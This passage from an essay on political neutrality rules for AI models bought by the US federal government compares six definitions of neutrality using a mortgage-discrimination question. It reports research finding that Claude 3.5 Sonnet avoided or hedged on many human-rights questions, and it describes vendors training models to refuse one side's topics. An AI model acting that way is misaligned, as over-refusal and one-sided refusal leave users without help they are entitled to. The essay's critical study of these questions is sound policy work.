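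Patten gives a principled reason to exclude some positions. He thinks the state owes people neutrality because everyone should have a fair opportunity to live by their own values, so it doesn't owe neutrality to views that would deny others that opportunity. By this standard, an answer about voting law needn't include a white nationalist's proposal to take the vote away from Black citizens. Excluding it does take a side, since the standard rests on a liberal idea of equal freedom that a white nationalist rejects, but the US Constitution already takes that side.

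Patten's standard is harder to apply to the ideas in Trump's order. A critic of DEI could say that racial preferences deny individuals equal treatment, so a model needn't give the case for them. A supporter could say that abandoning those preferences would deny some groups a fair opportunity, so a model needn't give the critic's case. Excluding either view would mean taking a side in the debate.

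### Strong and weak neutrality

Rozenshtein co-wrote the argument about baselines, but he still thinks the government can reasonably ask for neutral models. He distinguishes between strong and weak neutrality. Strong neutrality means having no standpoint at all, which he considers a fantasy because every choice in building a model embeds some value. A weakly neutral model doesn't take "firm, unsolicited stances on contested social and political issues" unless it makes this clear to the user. He points out that people can tell an open-minded conversation partner from a dogmatic activist, even though both have opinions.

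This distinction resolves much of the argument about baselines. Suppose an employee asks how to fill in a parental leave form and the model adds a lecture, whether on feminism or on traditional motherhood. An official can identify the fault without knowing what a perfectly neutral position on either subject would be.

The definition still requires someone to sort settled questions from open ones, because it includes the word "contested". The word "unsolicited" is also ambiguous. A user who asks a model whether abortion should be legal has arguably solicited an opinion. One official might think the model may then give its view, while another might expect it only to describe the debate.

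Weak neutrality isn't free of values either. Some activists believe staying neutral about racism helps preserve it, so they would reject the open-minded conversation partner as a model of good conduct. The legal scholar Michael Perry, whom Iwasa quotes, goes further, arguing that nobody can give a neutral justification for neutral politics. Larmore would take this objection seriously. According to *State Neutrality and Controversial Values in On Liberty*, he criticises John Stuart Mill for defending neutral principles with a controversial ideal of individuality, because he thinks the justification should be neutral too.

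Patten's answer is more convincing. He holds that a state can choose neutrality for reasons that are not themselves neutral. The United States might stay neutral in a quarrel between Denmark and Norway to stay friends with Sweden. That motive isn't neutral, but the United States could still treat Denmark and Norway alike. A government can likewise ask for even-handed chatbots because it values fair service to all taxpayers. Someone who rejects that value can object to the policy, but can't infer from the government's motive that the chatbots favour a party.

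### Taking sides by degrees

Fisher and colleagues still recommend that developers approximate neutrality, quoting Raz's remark that it "can be a matter of degree". Yet Iwasa reports that Raz thought the state could not even approximate neutrality between ideas of the good life. The two claims can be reconciled. Once somebody has fixed a baseline, one policy can clearly be closer to it than another, but Raz doubted that there was any rational way to fix the baseline.

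But some comparisons give the same result under almost any baseline. A chatbot that ended every answer about taxes by urging the user to vote Republican would be less neutral than one that explained both parties' plans, whether the baseline is equal treatment of the parties, the median voter's position or the view of most economists. Officials need a precise baseline only when the difference between two models or two rules is small.

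Treating neutrality as a matter of degree helps defenders of the order in one respect. A critic can't dismiss a neutrality rule as partisan merely because its drafters treated the 2020 election as settled, since anyone writing such a rule would have to decide whether it is. Patten also allows that other important values can outweigh neutrality, and truthfulness is a good candidate.

Treating neutrality as a matter of degree makes the order harder to defend in another respect. If the aim is to take as few sides as possible, drafters should take only those the rule requires. Trump's drafters didn't need to name DEI, since OMB later stated the same ban without naming it.

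A defender might borrow Chris Rufo's argument that choosing values is inevitable, and conclude that Trump was simply open about his. Openness is a virtue, and it makes the order easier to criticise. But even if every rule takes some side, that doesn't make every side equally necessary. Referees have to make judgment calls, but that is no reason to name one team in the rule against fouls. Rufo's argument would also justify a Democratic president naming social conservatism in a similar order, as long as the president was open about it.

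No government can define neutral model behaviour without taking a standpoint, because it must at least decide which facts are settled and which views deserve a hearing, and some citizens will reject those decisions. But some definitions are more partisan than others, because a government can limit itself to the judgments it needs.

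## Which definitions of neutrality take fewer sides?

A government that wants neutral models could write at least six different rules, and a vendor could satisfy each of them in form only.

| Definition | The rule in a sentence | How to comply in form only |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | A model must answer requests that differ only in their political side equally well. | Make both answers equally vague |
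| Balanced presentation | On contested questions, a model must present the significant views fairly. | Add a feeble version of the unwelcome view |
| No opinions | A model must not give a view of its own on contested questions. | Convey the view through the choice of facts |
| Expert consensus | A model must state what most qualified researchers conclude. | Pick the researchers to suit the conclusion |
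| Disclosure | Developers may build in judgments that users can readily see. | Bury the judgments in a long document |
| User adjustment | Users must be able to choose the standpoint of an answer. | Offer settings that change only the tone |

Suppose a federal employee asks a model, "Is systemic racism the reason Black mortgage applicants are refused more often?" The six rules require different answers. The question also tests the DEI example, because Trump lists systemic racism as a DEI concept in the order's purpose section.

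### What the mortgage question asks

The question's premise, that lenders refuse Black applicants more often, is true. Naked Capitalism's *Financial Times Study Finding Blacks Twice as Likely as Whites to Have* (2025) discusses a newspaper analysis that found Black applicants about twice as likely as white applicants to be turned down.

The cause of the racial gap in mortgage refusals is harder to establish. An older investigation that News 12 republished found that lenders approved fewer Black applicants than white ones with similar incomes and debts, but the reporters had no access to credit scores. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025) used confidential application data in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* and found that differences in measurable risk, such as credit scores and debt, explain most of the gap. A gap of 1 to 2 percentage points remained, and risks missing from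 their data explained at least some of it. The working-paper version concludes that unequal treatment by lenders has recently played "a more limited role" than earlier research suggested.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that lenders refuse 20 of every 100 Black applicants and 10 of every 100 white applicants. If differences in risk explained eight points of that ten-point gap, lenders treating similar applicants differently could explain at most two.

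That still doesn't explain why the risk scores differ. Naked Capitalism, a finance blog, distrusts credit scores as a control because lenders have given people of colour worse terms in the past, and expensive loans are harder to repay. Applicants can also end up without a mortgage even if they aren't refused. *Racial Disparities in the Mortgage Application Process* (Meehan and Park, 2025) covers over 37 million applications and also counts incomplete files, withdrawals and approved loans that borrowers rejected.

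The rest of the question depends on values. Suppose everyone agreed that lenders now apply one formula to all applicants, and that past discrimination lowered many Black applicants' scores. Some people would call the result systemic racism because the formula passes on an old injustice. Others would reserve "racism" for unequal treatment and say that a lender has to consider risk. More mortgage data wouldn't settle this, so a model that answers with a plain "yes" or "no" takes a side.

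### Equal treatment of mirrored requests

To apply this definition, an official needs a second question that mirrors the first. A reasonable choice is "Are differences in credit risk the reason Black mortgage applicants are refused more often?" A model that answered this question with figures, but answered the first with a lecture about the word "racism", would treat the two sides unequally. A better model would use the same evidence in both answers.

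The official could instead ask whether racism is why white applicants are refused more often. That question has a false premise, although it looks more symmetrical, and the official would penalise a model for an answer that corrected the premise.

Equal treatment tends to help the side with weaker evidence, since that side can demand an equally full answer. It therefore suits requests for advocacy, such as a speech for or against a lending law, better than questions of fact. It also permits a model to be equally hostile to both sides. Fisher and colleagues call a broader version "uniform neutrality" and note that a model could pass by expressing the same feeling about Trump and Obama, even if each answer is biased.

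The DEI example wouldn't change the mortgage answer under this rule, because the official compares two answers and doesn't need a list of dogmas. The example might still influence which pairs the official thinks of testing.

### Balanced presentation and the British rules

Under a balance rule, the model would have to present three explanations: differences in risk, current discrimination by lenders, and the lasting effects of past discrimination. Someone has to decide which explanations are significant and how much weight each deserves. British broadcasters have worked under a balance rule for decades.

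The UK Parliament requires broadcasters to show "due impartiality" on political controversies, and the regulator Ofcom enforces this. Ofcom's *Section five* defines "due" as adequate or appropriate to the subject and the type of programme, so broadcasters needn't give every view equal time. On major controversies, they must include "an appropriately wide range of significant views" and give them due weight. Under the *Broadcasting Act 1990*, impartiality did not require "absolute neutrality on every issue or detachment from fundamental democratic principles". British law thus openly sided with democracy, but it did not label any party's ideas a distortion.

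Ofcom counts an issue as controversial if politicians, industry or the media are debating it. Politicians can therefore create a controversy by disputing a fact, though broadcasters still must not misrepresent facts. The rule tends to favour established views that have well-known spokespeople. Trans Media Watch, a campaign group, complains that Ofcom's idea of impartiality may not always reflect how minorities see an issue.

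Broadcasters have disputed what regulators should measure balance against. The Russian state channel RT argued that its viewers already knew the dominant view from other media, so its programmes could supply the Russian one. According to Wiggin, a law firm, Ofcom refused to take this into account because a broadcaster can't achieve due impartiality by implication alone. The High Court dismissed RT's challenge in 2020, according to another law firm, Charles Russell Speechlys. An AI vendor could try the same argument, claiming that its right-leaning model balances a left-leaning press.

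Wiggin reports that GB News, a channel popular with right-wing viewers, defended an interview with the Conservative chancellor Jeremy Hunt by saying that it had aired a range of opinions and exposed divisions within his party. By that standard, a model's answer could count as balanced even if all three of its explanations for mortgage refusals were conservative.

The channel's most expensive dispute was over a February 2024 programme in which Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, took an audience's questions. Ofcom decided that he had received a "mostly uncontested platform" before an election and fined GB News £100,000. The channel replied that it had planned a similar programme with the Labour leader, but that Labour had put it on hold because of Ofcom's investigation. The High Court upheld the fine on 4 December 2026. Glass reports in *GB News loses High Court challenge against Ofcom over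 Rishi Sunak show* that the judge held that broadcasters must achieve an impartial outcome, and that a duty of outcome "is not a duty of best endeavours". GB News is considering an appeal, according to RadioToday's *GB News loses court challenge over Ofcom fine* (2026).

Vendors and the GSA disagree about the same thing: trade associations want vendors to promise only reasonable efforts. The British judge relied on broadcasters having full editorial control. A vendor has less control because its model generates a new answer each time, so it is fairer to hold the vendor responsible for a pattern of answers than for one bad reply.

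Critics also accuse Ofcom of enforcing the rule too weakly. Barnett (2026) argues in *Ofcom is not doing its job on impartiality* that Ofcom invented a distinction between news and current affairs that lets politicians present programmes about the day's news. The Week's *The rise of GB News* describes panels in which one little-known liberal, whom critics call the "token leftie", faces a hostile presenter and another guest. A model could treat the systemic-racism explanation the same way by giving it one weak sentence after three paragraphs on credit risk.

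People can disagree about whether the same programmes comply with a rule. *Rusbridger says report shows GB News now 'Reform TV'* (Brooker) describes a review in which more than 20 journalists gave 15 GB News programmes an average of 1.4 out of five for compliance. Ofcom had seen no substantive issue in the complaints it received about some of them. GB News called the review partisan, and the magazine that published it was founded to oppose Brexit. Removing "such as DEI" from Trump's order would not prevent such disputes, but neither side could cite the order's own wording as evidence of bias.

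Under a balance rule, the DEI example could change the mortgage answer considerably. An official might treat systemic racism as dogma and penalize the model for including it, even though an answer without it would omit one of the significant views.

### The US fairness doctrine

From 1949 to 1987, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had a balance rule called the fairness doctrine, which required radio and television stations to cover controversial public issues and air contrasting views held by "responsible elements". The FCC asked whether a station had acted reasonably and in good faith, without judging which view was right. Its penalties ranged from ordering a station to air the missing view to taking away the station's licence.

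The Supreme Court upheld the doctrine in 1969, in a case about a station that refused to give the author Fred Cook time to answer an attack. The Court reasoned that frequencies were scarce, so the government could require license holders to share them. The Congressional Research Service's *Fairness Doctrine* notes that the doctrine did not single out any viewpoint as objectionable, which is its main difference from Trump's clause.

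But the doctrine gave stations a reason to avoid controversy. The FCC received many more complaints about missing views than about missing issues, so a station was safest if it ignored a controversial issue. One station in southern California dropped a series on religious cults that it had already spent money on, because it feared the cost of a challenge. In 1985 the FCC concluded that the doctrine was suppressing speech. Much of its evidence came from broadcasters, who had an interest in ending the rule, but they did have an incentive to avoid controversial issues.

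Congress voted in 1987 to write the Fairness Doctrine into law, but President Ronald Reagan vetoed the bill, according to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Fairness Doctrine*. The FCC abolished the doctrine that August, objecting to having to decide which issues mattered and which views were significant enough to air. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Back to Muzak?* credits the repeal with the growth of talk radio. Conservatives who accept that account have reason to worry about what a vague neutrality rule might do to chatbots.

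Both broadcasting rules were more intrusive than Trump's order because they governed what private stations told the public. A vendor could still avoid controversial topics, as the stations did, if it trained its model to change the subject.

### Declining to give opinions

A government could require something close to that. Under a no-opinions rule, the model would report the refusal rates and the research, say that people disagree about whether to call the result racism, and stop.

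An official would have to decide what counts as an opinion. "Most of the gap reflects measurable risk" is a finding, but it could sound like an opinion to someone who thinks the risk measures are unfair. The rule tends to favour people content with current lending practice, because a list of facts without a judgment gives nobody a reason to change it. Even facts can look like endorsements. In an example from Fisher and colleagues, a user asks what share of a budget should go to schools, and the model replies that the current share is 30%, which the user may take as a recommendation.

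The rule can also make a model too cautious. Fisher and colleagues tested four models, since replaced by newer ones, on questions about rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They thought these questions deserved direct answers, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet avoided 16.7% of them and gave several viewpoints on another 68.8%. This standard was the researchers' own, but few people would want a government chatbot to present slavery as a topic with two sides.

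The DEI example could make refusals one-sided. A cautious vendor might train its model to refuse whenever a user mentions systemic racism but to discuss credit risk freely. Each refusal would look neutral on its own, yet the model would help one side more than the other.

### Deference to expert consensus

This definition produces the clearest answer to the empirical part of the question. The model's answer would be that recent research attributes most of the gap in loan refusals to measurable risk and less of it to unequal treatment by lenders.

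Deciding whose consensus counts is difficult. Economists who study lenders' decisions can say how much of the gap remains after they account for credit scores, while historians and sociologists may know more about why the scores differ. An official who consulted only economists would get a narrower answer than one who consulted all three groups, and both could claim to be following the experts.

The rule favours opinions that are common among academics in the chosen field. That often helps the American left, but the mortgage research counts against the view that today's lenders are to blame for the whole gap. Expertise also helps little with the evaluative part, because knowing a lot about mortgages doesn't give an economist special authority on how to use the word "racism".

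Because DEI is the dogma the order names, an official might dismiss research on structural causes as ideology but keep the research on credit scores. The answer could then mislead the employee about what researchers study, even if every statement in it were accurate.

### Leaving the judgment to users

The remaining definitions tolerate a slant as long as users know about it or choose it.

Under a disclosure rule, the model could answer the mortgage question "yes" or "no" if its developer had disclosed the assumption behind the answer. The developer might state, for example, that the model treats unequal outcomes as evidence of racism. Someone must decide which assumptions need disclosing, and this favours those the developer considers too ordinary to mention. A developer who thinks of racism only as individual prejudice may not notice that this is an assumption.

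Fisher and colleagues propose a "Political Nutrition Label" that would list a model's leanings on several dimensions and possible sources of those leanings, such as its training data. They leave open who should decide what goes on it. They also cite research in which biased models influenced people's political decisions even when those people knew about the bias. Ofcom requires broadcasters to tell viewers at the outset when a programme presents a personal view, but it also warns that this disclosure may not be enough.

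The DEI example makes disclosure riskier for a vendor whose model assumes systemic racism exists than for one whose model assumes it doesn't, because systemic racism is a concept named in the order's purpose section.

Letting users adjust the model goes further. An employee investigating unfair lending could ask the model to explore structural causes, while a bank examiner could ask it to analyze credit risk. Vought already lists customizable system instructions among the controls agencies may ask vendors about.

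The rule leaves officials to decide how the model behaves by default and which facts no setting may change. Most users will probably keep the default, so whoever chooses it has the most influence. When people do adjust the model, the rule favours opinions they already hold, since people tend to prefer models that agree with them. On a public website, the agency would choose the standpoint, not the citizen asking the question. An administration could then set every benefits chatbot to its own politics and call this a user preference.

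If an employee asks for a structural explanation, the DEI example shouldn't change the answer, because the order permits judgments that the user prompts. The example could affect the default answer, when the employee has expressed no preference and the official has to decide what is normal.

### China's approved values

All six definitions are at least attempts at neutrality. China's government doesn't seek neutrality from the AI services that its public uses. Under its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), providers must "adhere to the core socialist values", and their services must not incite people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. The rules don't cover companies and researchers that develop the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China.

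China's final rules for public generative AI are milder than an earlier draft, which threatened fines, according to The Decoder's *China demands public generative AI conform to core values of socialism*.

A Chinese chatbot would probably be allowed to attribute mortgage refusals in the US to systemic racism. Asking it whether Chinese banks discriminate against Uyghurs would better test how restricted its answers are.

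Trump's order is much less restrictive than China's rule, since it covers only federal purchases and doesn't require models to praise an approved doctrine. But both governments have written an official opinion about particular ideas into a rule for AI. China's is easier to recognise as partisan because the Chinese government doesn't call it neutral.

### A redrafted neutrality principle

No single definition handles the whole mortgage question well. Evidence should decide the empirical part, but not whether to use the word "racism". Equal treatment works for speeches and essays, while disclosure helps users recognise choices that remain. A redraft of Section 3(b) could give each of them the job it does best:

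1. On questions of fact, a model must state what the best available evidence supports and how certain it is, whichever side this helps.
2. On questions of value that divide the public, a model must not volunteer a view of its own. If a user asks about such a question, it must describe the main positions in terms their supporters would accept.
3. A model must give comparable help to users who ask it to argue for opposing positions.
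4. Developers must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments unless users ask for them or can readily see them.
5. Explaining a contested concept is not in itself a breach. A breach is a systematic pattern of favouring or disfavouring any party, ideology or viewpoint.

The last rule borrows from the Energy Department's contract clause. The redraft also uses evidence as the test for facts and public disagreement as the test for values, so a party couldn't reopen the 2020 election result just by disputing it.

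Drafters who want to include examples should describe what a model does. They could mention a model that adds praise for diversity targets to answers about hiring, one that adds attacks on those targets, and one that repeats its owner's political opinions. Naming an ideology from each side would be harder to do fairly. For example, "such as DEI or white nationalism" pairs ideas that have wide mainstream support with a movement that both parties reject.

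The redraft resolves the critics' objection to the wording, because a Democratic president could issue the same five rules without changing a word. The redraft would not satisfy the civil liberties groups that want no neutrality requirement, because officials would still have to separate facts from values. That would be hardest on questions such as who counts as a woman.

Defenders would still get most of what they say they want. A model that regularly made errors like picturing George Washington as Black would break the first rule. A model that celebrated every race except white people would break the third, and a secret instruction to promote diversity targets would break the fourth. The answer about misgendering and nuclear war would count only as part of a pattern, which seems right for one foolish reply to a trick question.

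People who agree with Chris Rufo would lose something under the fifth rule, because it lets a model explain concepts such as critical race theory. A model could tell the employee that measurable risk accounts for most of the gap in refusals, that researchers still study why risk differs by race, and that people disagree about whether to call this systemic racism. An official who wanted the last two points removed could no longer cite the word "DEI" and would have to argue that the answer was inaccurate or part of a slanted pattern.

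Changing Section 3(b) alone would not be enough, because officials could still consult the list of concepts in the purpose section. A president would also have to delete that list or state that it doesn't define ideology. Enforcement would remain a weakness too, because the officials who judge models work for the president, whereas Ofcom is a regulator separate from the ministers whose interviews it judges.
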